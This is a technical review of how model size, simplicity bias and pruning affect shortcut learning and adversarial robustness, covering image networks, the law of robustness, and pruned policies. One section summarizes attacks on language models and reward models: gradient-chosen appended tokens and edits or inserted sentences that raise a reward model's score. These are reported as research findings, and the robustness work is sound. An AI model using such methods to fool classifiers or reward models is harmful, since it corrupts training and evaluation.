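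They also proved a version of this for linear classifiers with many added noise inputs. Each training example has its own random noise pattern, so a classifier can memorize an example by putting weight on its pattern, which hardly affects other predictions. The sum of the squared weights then grows with the number of memorized examples. If the classifier uses the shortcut, this sum can be as low as a + b·n_min, where n_min is the number of minority examples. If it uses only the true feature, the sum is at least c·n, where n is the total number of examples. The constants a, b and c don't depend on n_min or n. Training converges to the classifier that fits the data with the smallest weights for its margin, so that classifier uses the shortcut when the minority is small enough. Reweighting the examples doesn't change which classifier training converges to. The full theorem covers extreme cases,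 in which the shortcut fails on at most one example in 2,001. In these cases, the worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise inputs, but can be below a quarter with none.

The explanation suggests a different remedy, discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size, which makes the shortcut a less simple way to fit the data. This left only 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then had both lower worst-group error and lower average error than smaller ones. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the smallest network trained with reweighting, and their average errors were about the same (11.1% and 11.3%). However, protecting the rare group raised average error, which was only 4.6% for a large network trained on all the data without reweighting.

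The small models were therefore more robust because they couldn't memorize, not because they had learned a simpler rule. A strong penalty on squared weights, which also discourages memorizing, greatly reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models, although on CelebA a small network remained the best even with the penalty.

### Model size without group labels

Reweighting and subsampling by group both require someone to record the group of every training example. Sagawa and colleagues found that, without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every network size, including the smallest: above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds.

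Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this situation more widely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the width and depth of several image networks and of BERT, an early language model, and trained them in the ordinary way. Larger models did no worse on the rarest groups in any setting. Size made almost no difference when training started from random weights. When training started from a *pretrained* model, which had already learned from another large dataset, larger models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The worst-group error on Waterbirds was about 18% lower with a pretrained 152-layer network than with a pretrained 18-layer one. Size had little effect on two CelebA tasks, even with pretraining.

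These findings do not contradict the earlier ones, because increasing network size was harmful only with reweighting. They also don't show that large pretrained models avoid shortcuts. Pham and colleagues compared their ordinary training with published results for *group DRO*, which uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Using group labels made much more difference than the size of the network. Worst-group accuracy was 39.5% with ordinary training and 84.6% with group DRO on Waterbirds, 58.4% and 88.3% on CelebA, and 67.5% and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

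In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested newer pretrained image models along with BERT and found that larger models are generally better for the worst group, but only if training also balances the classes suitably, which requires class labels but no group labels. No balancing method worked on every dataset. Discarding examples from the larger class did harm on Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, because it also removed most of the few landbirds on water. On CelebA, showing the network the smaller class more often made worst-group accuracy collapse over a long training run, probably because the network overfitted to repeated images of the few blond men. A mixture of the two methods beat both on Waterbirds, though not on CelebA.

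### Shortcuts as short descriptions

Whether training leads to a shortcut also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive a prediction about this from *two-part description length*. Suppose two people have the same photographs and one of them wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a rule p and then send whatever information the rule leaves out. The total length is

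L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the rule gives to the true label of example i. A label that the rule predicts with certainty costs nothing, and a surprising one costs several bits. The hypothesis is that a trained network approximates the rule with the shortest total.

For example, suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong about 5% of birds, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits and is always right. If the background rule gives its answer a probability of 95%, encoding a label takes 0.07 bits when the rule is right and 4.32 when it is wrong, an average of 0.286 bits per bird. With 1,000 photographs, the background rule has the shorter total, 386 bits against 1,000, despite about 50 mistakes. With 10,000, its total grows to 2,964 bits while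 the shape rule's stays at 1,000, so the correct rule is now shorter. The totals are equal at 900/0.286, or about 3,140 photographs. If the background rule were wrong 10% of the time, they would be equal at about 1,920.

More data does not always favor the robust rule. Suppose the shape rule is wrong about 2% of birds because some photographs are unclear, and a 5,000-bit rule avoids these errors by also recognizing particular photographers' watermarks. The shape rule then has the shortest total only between about 6,200 and 28,300 photographs. Below that range the background rule has the shortest total, and above it the watermark rule does, although the watermark rule may fail on pictures by a new photographer. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes make a model more robust.

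They tested both predictions on images of digits, training networks to tell whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color was an unreliable shortcut, and in some experiments a pattern of pixels along the edge was a watermark. They measured each rule's length by training networks on data in which only one feature carried information, and adding up the extra prediction error until the network had learned that feature. They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the main feature changed. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to the digit's shape earlier when color was less reliable, and switched away from the watermark later when the set of watermark patterns was larger. The networks switched gradually, though, while the theory predicts sudden jumps.

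This is good evidence for the account, but the way length is measured makes it less surprising. A feature counts as simple if networks learn it from few examples, so we would expect networks to rely on such features when datasets are small. Predicting the dataset size at which the switch happens is a stricter test. The candidate rules also used separate features, whereas in real tasks many features are partly predictive and a model may blend them.

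The account explains why 50,000 joined images did not lead the networks to use the photographs. The digit rule made no mistakes, so a longer rule would only have added to the total description length. The unreliable linear feature is harder to explain, because it misclassified about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples and the networks still did not switch to the slab rule. That would contradict the account only if the slab rule takes fewer bits to describe than the mistakes take to correct, and Shah and colleagues did not measure the rule's length.

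Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining helps because a pretrained network already contains much of the robust rule, so the rest takes fewer bits to describe. This explanation would fit the results on Waterbirds, but their experiments did not test it.

### Training against the bias

The most direct way to counter a shortcut is to change how often it works. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with two inputs. The true feature has strength β_c and always matches the label, while the spurious one has strength β_s and matches it with probability α. The model favors the shortcut if

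β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The left side is the average agreement between the spurious input and the label, and the right side is the same quantity for the true feature. If the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time, it has the advantage once it is 1.11 times as strong as the true feature. At 60%, it has to be five times as strong, and at 50% it has no advantage at any strength. Balancing the groups therefore removes the shortcut's advantage, but this requires knowing what the shortcut is.

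Some methods try to work without that knowledge. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) briefly trains a small language model, finds the examples where its loss remains high, and includes more copies or paraphrases of them when training the main model. This lowered the main model's loss on held-out text, which is evidence of better prediction but not of resistance to any particular shortcut. Another approach, which *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes in a review of countermeasures, is to train a collection of models and select one that uses patterns ordinary training misses, but someone still has to decide which model to trust.

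Rare examples that contradict a shortcut may also correct it without special treatment. According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), once a model has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that agree with it barely change the weights. The exceptions then have more influence, and in a capable enough model they can overcome the simplicity bias. But a model can also fit the exceptions by memorizing them, as the large reweighted networks did on CelebA.

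Weakening simplicity bias has mixed results. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studied Muon, a training algorithm used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Ordinary gradient descent tends to learn features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Muon makes each weight update the same size in every direction, so it learns strong and weak features together. The researchers trained networks on MNIST images with one added pixel whose position gave away the digit, then tested them on images without it. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but gradient descent reached higher peak accuracy when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the stronger feature and gradient descent learned it first.

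Losing the bias can also keep a network from learning a rule that covers new cases. In another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, a small linear network had to apply the same mapping between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network learned the common rule when trained with gradient descent and got the other combinations right. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it fitted the training data just as well but memorized each combination separately and failed on the rest.

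A stronger simplicity bias can improve large pretrained models. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted the bias while fine-tuning versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Strengthening the bias consistently improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the relative gains in average accuracy were 4.8%, 9.9% and 4.8% for three models. The shifts came from newly collected images and different camera locations, not from a planted feature that stopped predicting the label.

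## Network size and resistance to attack and corruption

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, small networks did better on rare groups because they could not memorize the exceptions to a shortcut. An attacker who makes small changes to inputs poses a different problem, because the network has to be right at each input and everywhere near it. Having fewer parameters has seldom helped against such attacks, and a theorem partly explains why.

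### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as two nested problems:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its label, and S for the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by up to a fixed amount. The inner problem is the attacker's. Mądry and colleagues solved it approximately with *projected gradient descent*, which calculates how to change the pixels to raise the loss, takes a small step, brings any pixel that has gone too far back to the limit, and repeats. The outer problem is ordinary training, but on the altered images.

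Researchers have found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. To see why, suppose an attacker can move each coordinate of a point by up to 1. A "minus" example is at (0, 0), and "plus" examples are at (3, 0) and (0, 3). The straight line x + y = 1.5 separates them. But the attacker can move the plus examples to (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the minus example to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them. Any straight line that puts both plus points on one side puts the halfway point there too, so no straight line withstands every attack. A boundary with a corner withstands them all if it labels a point "plus" whenever either coordinate is above 1.5.

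*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that larger adversarially trained image networks were more robust than smaller ones, with some exceptions under stronger attacks. Without adversarial training, a network of intermediate size was the most robust.

Not all the early results agreed. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reported that wider networks resisted gradient-following attacks, because their gradients were smaller, but not a stronger attack that uses optimization to search for the best change to the input. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore have come from testing with weak attacks.

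### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under certain conditions, a small network cannot fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant*, L, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Suppose a network outputs 1 for an image and the predicted label changes when the output reaches 0. To lower the output by 1, an attacker has to change the image by a distance of at least 1/L, so a small L guarantees some robustness.

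Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law says that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples, each consisting of d numbers, has

L ≥ √(nd/p).

One of the law's three main assumptions is that the labels contain noise and the network fits some of it. The network's mean squared error on the training data must be below the noise variance σ² by some margin ε, and the full bound is proportional to ε/σ. Without noise, the true rule might be smooth and need very few parameters, so no such law could hold.

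The data must also satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that a smooth function of a random input rarely strays far from its average. In symbols, for every function f with Lipschitz constant L,

Pr[ |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. If d is 784 and both c and L are 1, the output differs from its average by 0.2 or more at most about three times in ten million. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property, and so do points spread evenly over a sphere.

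Finally, the parameters must be bounded in size, and small changes to them must have small effects on the output. Otherwise a single parameter could store all the labels, as in the family sin(αx). Bubeck and Sellke prove that their law fails for three-layer networks if the weights can be arbitrarily large. For two-layer networks and Gaussian data, Bubeck and two other colleagues had conjectured that the law holds without this limit. Peter (2026) reports in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that a July 2026 paper by Shmalo proves the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and similar units.

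The idea of the proof is short. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and someone picks a function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, its outputs cluster around a single value. They can't cluster around both +1 and −1, so it must output at least one of these values rarely, with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). Roughly half the examples need that output, so the function fits all n of them with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²). For a class of N such functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most

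N·e^(−nd/L²),

which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/ln N). A network with p bounded parameters behaves much like a finite class in which ln N is about p, because rounding the parameters finely enough hardly changes the output. Substituting p for ln N gives the law.

This argument adds up probabilities in the same way as Blumer and colleagues' bound for finite classes. Their bound favors small classes because these are unlikely to contain a bad rule that fits by luck. But a small class is also unlikely to contain a smooth function that fits the noise, so here the same reasoning counts against small classes.

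MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. A network with 60,000 parameters that fits noisy labels on such data would have a Lipschitz constant of at least √784, or 28. With a million parameters the bound is about 6.9, and it falls to 1 only at 47 million. Halving the bound takes four times as many parameters. In the law, the inputs are scaled so that a typical one has a length of about 1, so a constant of 28 would allow the output to fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of only 0.036.

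Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST, where accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. Because images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150. The law then predicts roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the results than the tens of thousands predicted by the old rule of one parameter per equation. The comparison is still weak evidence for the law, because the range of effective dimensions is wide, MNIST has little label noise, and the experiments measured accuracy on new images under attack, not the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits the training data. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

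### Necessary but not sufficient

The law sets a lower limit on L, so it rules out a smooth fit by a network that is too small, but it doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough for some smooth function to fit the data. Their example puts a smooth bump around each training input, with the label as its height, and outputs 0 at a distance of 1 or more from every training input. But two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are usually about 1.4 apart, so this function, though smooth, outputs 0 for almost every new input and is useless for prediction.

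Training might also produce a steep function when a smooth one is available. Peter cites a 2023 study by Bombari and colleagues of random-feature models, the kind Belkin and colleagues used to demonstrate double descent. These models were non-robust by the study's measure of sensitivity, no matter how large they were. Another type of model in the study became robust at about the size the law requires.

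The Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so a large one doesn't prove that an attacker can succeed near real inputs. According to Bubeck and Sellke, a function can fit all the noisy labels even if its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so it is almost flat at nearly all inputs. The law therefore rules out a smoothness guarantee for small networks that fit noise, but it doesn't predict how often attacks on them will work.

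The factor d in the law depends on the assumption that the data satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption. Its bound for arbitrary data within a bounded region is only about √(n/p), which falls to 1 for MNIST at 60,000 parameters. Peter's theorem covers an intermediate case, in which large deviations are more common than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds in this case if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Above that, the bound falls in proportion to 1/p instead of 1/√p, so the case for a very large network is weaker.

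The law also applies to small networks trained by *distillation*, in which engineers train a large network and then train a small one to imitate it. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation improves the small network's bound by at most a factor that depends on the logarithm of the large network's size.

But a network can avoid this problem by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite 2020 experiments by Leslie Rice and colleagues as support. Those experiments concerned *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks and then declines during adversarial training, even though accuracy under attack on the training images keeps rising. Stopping near the peak avoids much of the decline. Overfitting can therefore harm robustness, as proponents of simpler networks argue, but this remedy shortens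 training without changing the number of parameters.

More training data can also improve robustness. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that, with a fixed amount of training data, capacity and robustness had no simple relation in networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Networks with more capacity tended to be more robust when they had enough data and more prone to overfitting or instability when they did not.

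### Measurements on images

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 pretrained vision models on altered ImageNet pictures and related collections. The alterations included random changes of color, patterns laid over the picture, noise and blur, and artistic renderings. Attack success is the share of pictures that a model first classifies correctly and then gets wrong after the alteration. Averaged over six groups of alterations, the results fit the line

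attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(parameters).

A model with ten times as many parameters was about 13 percentage points less vulnerable. The line gives a vulnerability of 42% for a network with 25.6 million parameters and 20% for one with 1.14 billion. This trend can't continue indefinitely, since the line would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters.

Larger models usually have more training data, which could explain the trend. In this sample, model size and dataset size had a correlation of 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

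attack success (%) = 137.67 − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 log₁₀(training images).

The effect of model size hardly changed. The datasets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and that whole range accounts for only about 2 points in the formula. The four DINOv2 models are a cleaner comparison because they all trained on the same 142 million images. The larger ones were again more robust, so the number of images does not seem to explain the trend.

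Image quality and network design are harder to rule out. The largest DINOv2 model had an attack success rate of 10.3%, about half what the line predicts for its size. Swinv2-L, with 198 million parameters, had a rate of 16.8% where the line predicts 30%, a difference as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in size. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale. In another of their tests, fine-tuning a 25.6-million-parameter network on pictures with overlaid patterns brought it close to human accuracy on similar patterns without adding parameters. The improvement did not carry over to patterns in new colors.

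"Attack" is also a misleading word for these alterations, because none of them used the model's gradients and most were the same kind of change for every model. The study is good evidence that larger vision models better withstand corruption and changes of style, but it provides little evidence about how they fare against an attacker who searches for a particular network's weak points.

*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2025) found a similar trend among very small networks. Each had one hidden layer and learned to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. When a random patch of 7 by 7 pixels was blacked out in each test image, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.847 with 24 hidden units, 0.860 with 48 and 0.862 with 64. The network with 64 units also did better than the one with 24 at every level of random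 noise tested. These differences are small and come from three training runs per network. Larger networks were also slightly better on clean images, so part of their advantage may reflect better accuracy overall rather than greater resistance to corruption.

### A guarantee for learning from a prompt

Size can also matter when a model has to cope with an unfamiliar task. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied *in-context learning*, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They analyzed a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicts a number from d inputs after seeing N examples. The tasks in use come from a different distribution than expected, and ρ measures how far an adversary has shifted it. They proved that the worst-case error is at most

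error without the shift + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N,

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Here m is the dimension of each attention head, the part of the network that decides which examples to draw on. For a fixed increase in error, the shift that the model is guaranteed to tolerate grows with √m, so a model with four times the head dimension can tolerate twice the shift.

The dependence on m comes from a bound on how strongly the model responds to a change of task. The lemma cited for that bound does not include m, so the simulations are easier to interpret than the derivation. In simulations with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerated shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. Tests on 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters gave only qualitative support. The theorem concerns the width of one component and shifts in the distribution of tasks.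 It does not cover the number of parameters or changes to a single input.

### Language models under attack

The evidence on attacks against language models is more mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, on several classification tasks. One attack appended ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to a text, using the model's gradients to choose ones that would change its answer.

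Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. When models in the Pythia family judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no apparent difference.

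Adversarial training increased the benefit of size. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, and after training against one kind of attack they often resisted new kinds better. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models that search for relevant documents. The relation between size and resistance to attack was noisy in ordinary models but became regular after adversarial training. On unfamiliar kinds of queries and documents, performance improved steadily with size even without such training, though the amount of training data mattered more.

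Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, provide the clearest case of a vulnerability that grew with size. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested four attacks on three reward models from one family that, as far as they knew, had no adversarial training. In three of the attacks, they edited a bad answer until it scored higher than a good one. In the fourth, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted the attack as successful if the answer's score rose.

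| Parameters | Simple edits to letters and words | Swaps guided by gradients | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

Inserted sentences rarely fooled any of the models, but they fooled the largest about four times as often as the smallest. The middle-sized model resisted the other attacks best. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger model is not always safer. Training had a much bigger effect than size. When Tamber and colleagues trained a different 3-billion-parameter reward model on answers with inserted sentences, the success rate of that attack fell from 2.33% to 0.03%.

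All these comparisons depend on how hard the attacker tries. Against one of Tamber and colleagues' document-search models, adversarially trained, only 9% of attacks succeeded in a limited search, but 78% did in a longer one. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because the same amount of computing power may produce a weaker attack on a larger model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger language models took more computing power to attack but were not correspondingly more robust.

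The best argument for a smaller network in these studies is also about computation. Larger models in Howe and colleagues' experiments learned from fewer adversarial examples, but each example took more computation to process, and smaller models gained more robustness for the same amount of computation. At every size, doubling both sides' computation favored the attacker. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, a large enough model could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

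## Pruned networks and two theorems that seem to conflict

Training a smaller network from the start has seldom helped against attackers, but an engineer can also train a large network and then prune it by setting some of its weights to zero. Two results seem to disagree about whether pruning makes a network easier to attack. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) proves that pruning never weakens one kind of guarantee against attack. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) finds that networks that are easy to compress have a few very sensitive directions, which attackers exploit.

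*Unstructured* pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. *Structured* pruning removes whole neurons, or whole filters in an image network, which makes it easier to speed up computation on ordinary hardware. A related method replaces a layer's weight matrix with one of low *rank*, so that the layer's outputs depend on only a few weighted sums of its inputs.

### A guarantee that pruning never loosens

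Pedley and colleagues study *policies*, which are networks that choose actions for an agent such as a simulated robot. The attacker can change what the agent observes by a distance of up to ε, but can't change the actual state of the world. A policy's *value* is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. By the theorem,

value without attack − value under the worst attack ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε,

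where α depends on the size of the rewards and how quickly they lose weight over time, and c depends on how randomly the policy picks its actions. L̃ is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. For networks with common units such as ReLU, it is the product of one number per layer, the smaller of these two:

- the *Frobenius norm* ‖W‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights;
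- √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖_∞), where ‖W‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column and ‖W‖_∞ is the largest in any row.

Both numbers are at least as large as the *spectral norm* ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply an input's length. Setting a weight to zero removes a term from these sums and leaves the other terms unchanged, so neither number can rise, and therefore L̃ can't rise.

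However, removing a weight can increase the true magnification. The matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and multiplies the length of every input by √2, or 1.41. If we set the −1 to zero, the second output becomes x₁. The Frobenius norm falls from 2 to 1.73 and the other number stays at 2, so the layer's contribution to L̃ falls from 2 to 1.73. But the largest magnification rises from 1.41 to 1.62. For the input (0.85, 0.53), which has length 1, the first output stays at 1.38 while the second rises from 0.32 to 0.85, because the removed weight had been canceling part of it.

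The paper's title and abstract therefore go further than its theorem. According to the abstract, pruning never makes the policy less robust, but the proof shows only that pruning never raises one upper limit on the damage. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that this limit can be loose, and that pruning may raise a sharper limit based on the network's slope at a particular state.

The guarantee can be loose even under the paper's own experimental settings. Each step's reward counts 1% less than the previous step's, the random part of each action has a standard deviation of 0.1, and on one task ε is 0.075. The product α · c · ε is then about 5,900 times the largest reward available in one step, but no attack can lower the agent's total discounted reward by more than 200 times that one-step reward. The guarantee is therefore informative only if L̃ is below about 0.034, and a policy with an L̃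 that small would hardly respond to what it observes.

The guarantee also covers only the performance lost to the attack. Setting every weight to zero reduces L̃ to 0, because an agent that ignores its observations can't be misled by them, but it also makes the policy useless.

### The same total weight in fewer places

Barsbey and colleagues call a list of numbers compressible if a few of them account for nearly all of the total. They apply this definition to each layer in two ways. In *neuron compressibility*, the list contains each neuron's sum of absolute weights, so a few neurons hold nearly all of the layer's total absolute weight. In *spectral compressibility*, the list contains the *singular values* of the layer's weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm.

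Suppose a layer has h singular values, of which k dominate. Let s be the share of their total that lies outside those k, and let the smallest of the k be (1 − β) times the largest. Then

‖W‖₂ ≤ ((1 − s)/(1 − β)) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F.

The right side grows as k shrinks. A similar bound for neuron compressibility limits ‖W‖_∞, which matters when an attacker can change every input by up to a fixed amount. The spectral norm matters when the attacker's total change is limited in Euclidean distance. The Frobenius norm appears as a separate factor because doubling every weight in a layer doubles the layer's sensitivity but leaves its compressibility unchanged.

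A higher upper limit does not prove that the norm itself is higher. For that reason, a lower limit in the paper's appendix gives better support for the claim:

‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hs²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

The 4 × 4 identity matrix passes each of four inputs on unchanged. A second 4 × 4 matrix, with ones in its top row and zeros elsewhere, adds all four inputs into a single output. Both have four weights of 1 and twelve of 0, so they are equally sparse and have the same Frobenius norm, 2. The identity's four singular values are all 1, so k = 4 and the lower limit is 1. The second matrix has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is 2, so k = 1 and the lower limit is 2. In both cases the lower limit equals the spectral norm, so putting the same weights in one row doubles the largest magnification.

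The difference is greater for an attacker who can change every input by 0.1. Each of the identity's outputs then changes by 0.1, while the one-row matrix's output changes by 0.4.

Barsbey and colleagues extend the result to a whole network by multiplying the layers' limits together, with a correction for how well the sensitive directions of neighboring layers line up. In a test on small networks that sorted digits into two groups, the bound was about ten times too high, but it correlated at 0.947 with the extra loss that attacks caused.

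### Why both theorems hold

Pedley and colleagues leave the remaining weights fixed, so pruning reduces the layer's total weight. Barsbey and colleagues hold the total fixed and study what happens when it is concentrated in fewer neurons or directions. Deleting weights can't turn the identity matrix into the one-row matrix, because that would require adding three ones to the top row.

Training after pruning connects the two situations. If we delete three of the identity's four ones, its largest magnification is still 1 and its Frobenius norm falls to 1. If further training then returns the Frobenius norm to 2 while the deleted weights stay at zero, the surviving weight has to become 2, which doubles the largest magnification. The pruning theorem doesn't cover this increase in the surviving weight, only the deletion before it.

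The table compares the matrices used here. The third column is the number that each would contribute to L̃.

| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Contribution to L̃ | Largest magnification (Euclidean) | Largest row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 1], [1, −1]] | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| The same with the −1 set to zero | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 4 × 4 identity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 × 4, top row all ones | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
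| 4 × 4, a single weight of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

L̃ itself rates the one-row matrix as twice as sensitive as the identity, so the two papers agree about these matrices.

The pruning theorem also covers structured pruning, because deleting a neuron means setting all its weights to zero. For a single matrix, deleting whole rows or columns can't raise even the true spectral norm, whereas deleting individual weights can. The danger that Barsbey and colleagues describe comes from training that concentrates weight in a few neurons or directions, and it is present before any pruning. These results therefore don't show that unstructured pruning is safe and structured pruning is dangerous.

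In a network with several layers, deleting a neuron can still increase sensitivity if the neuron was canceling another one. For example, two identical neurons that feed the output with weights of 1 and −1 cancel out, but deleting one lets the other affect the output.

### Tests on simulated robots

Pedley and colleagues tested pruning on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator in which a body learns to move. Each policy network had two hidden layers of 256 units. Pruning began after the first quarter of training and continued in small steps while the remaining weights were still being trained, so the theorem applied to each deletion but not to the training between deletions.

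The paper's introduction reports up to 25% higher certified robustness while keeping at least 95% of the unpruned policy's ordinary performance. But its tables give rewards earned under four kinds of attack, not certified guarantees. The unpruned policies used for comparison already had a form of adversarial training. At the best pruning level for each task, removing the smallest weights raised the average reward under attack by 26% on Hopper, 24% on Walker2d and 23% on HalfCheetah. Ordinary performance was unchanged on Hopper, 33% higher on Walker2d and 2% higher on HalfCheetah.

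Pedley and colleagues place these best levels at moderate sparsity, with 30% to 70% of weights removed. But in their table of four pruning methods on three tasks, six of the twelve best levels are 85% or 90%. Average reward under attack was above the unpruned baseline in eleven of the twelve cases.

The gains are probably smaller than they look, because the researchers chose the best pruning level in each case using the same scores they reported, which favors lucky results. Scores also varied a lot across the five training runs. In seven of the twelve cases, the worst run scored below the unpruned baseline under attack, and for one method on Walker2d it reached only 22% of the baseline. Pruning often helped these agents, but it may not help an engineer who trains only one pruned policy.

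### Tests on compressible image networks

Barsbey and colleagues reset the Frobenius norm after every training step in several experiments to separate concentration from shrinking. In one, a network with a single hidden layer of 400 units learned to classify MNIST digits while a penalty encouraged spectral compressibility. A stronger penalty let the network keep its accuracy at a lower rank, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply.

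The attacks exploited the directions that the theory predicts. Attacks on 100 images used all of the 20 strongest directions in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, but concentrated on a few in a compressible network. In one example, an attacker who could see the weights found such a direction by the sixth step, while an attacker who could see only the network's outputs needed about 200 steps to find it.

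The effect also appeared in larger pretrained networks. The researchers fine-tuned two image transformers, ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on SVHN (photographed house numbers), with a penalty that concentrates weight in fewer neurons.

| Strength of penalty | ViT, ordinary accuracy | ViT, under attack | Swin, ordinary accuracy | Swin, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
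| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The strongest penalty lowered Swin's ordinary accuracy by only 1.4 points but its accuracy under attack by 30 points, so testing ordinary accuracy alone would have missed almost all of the damage.

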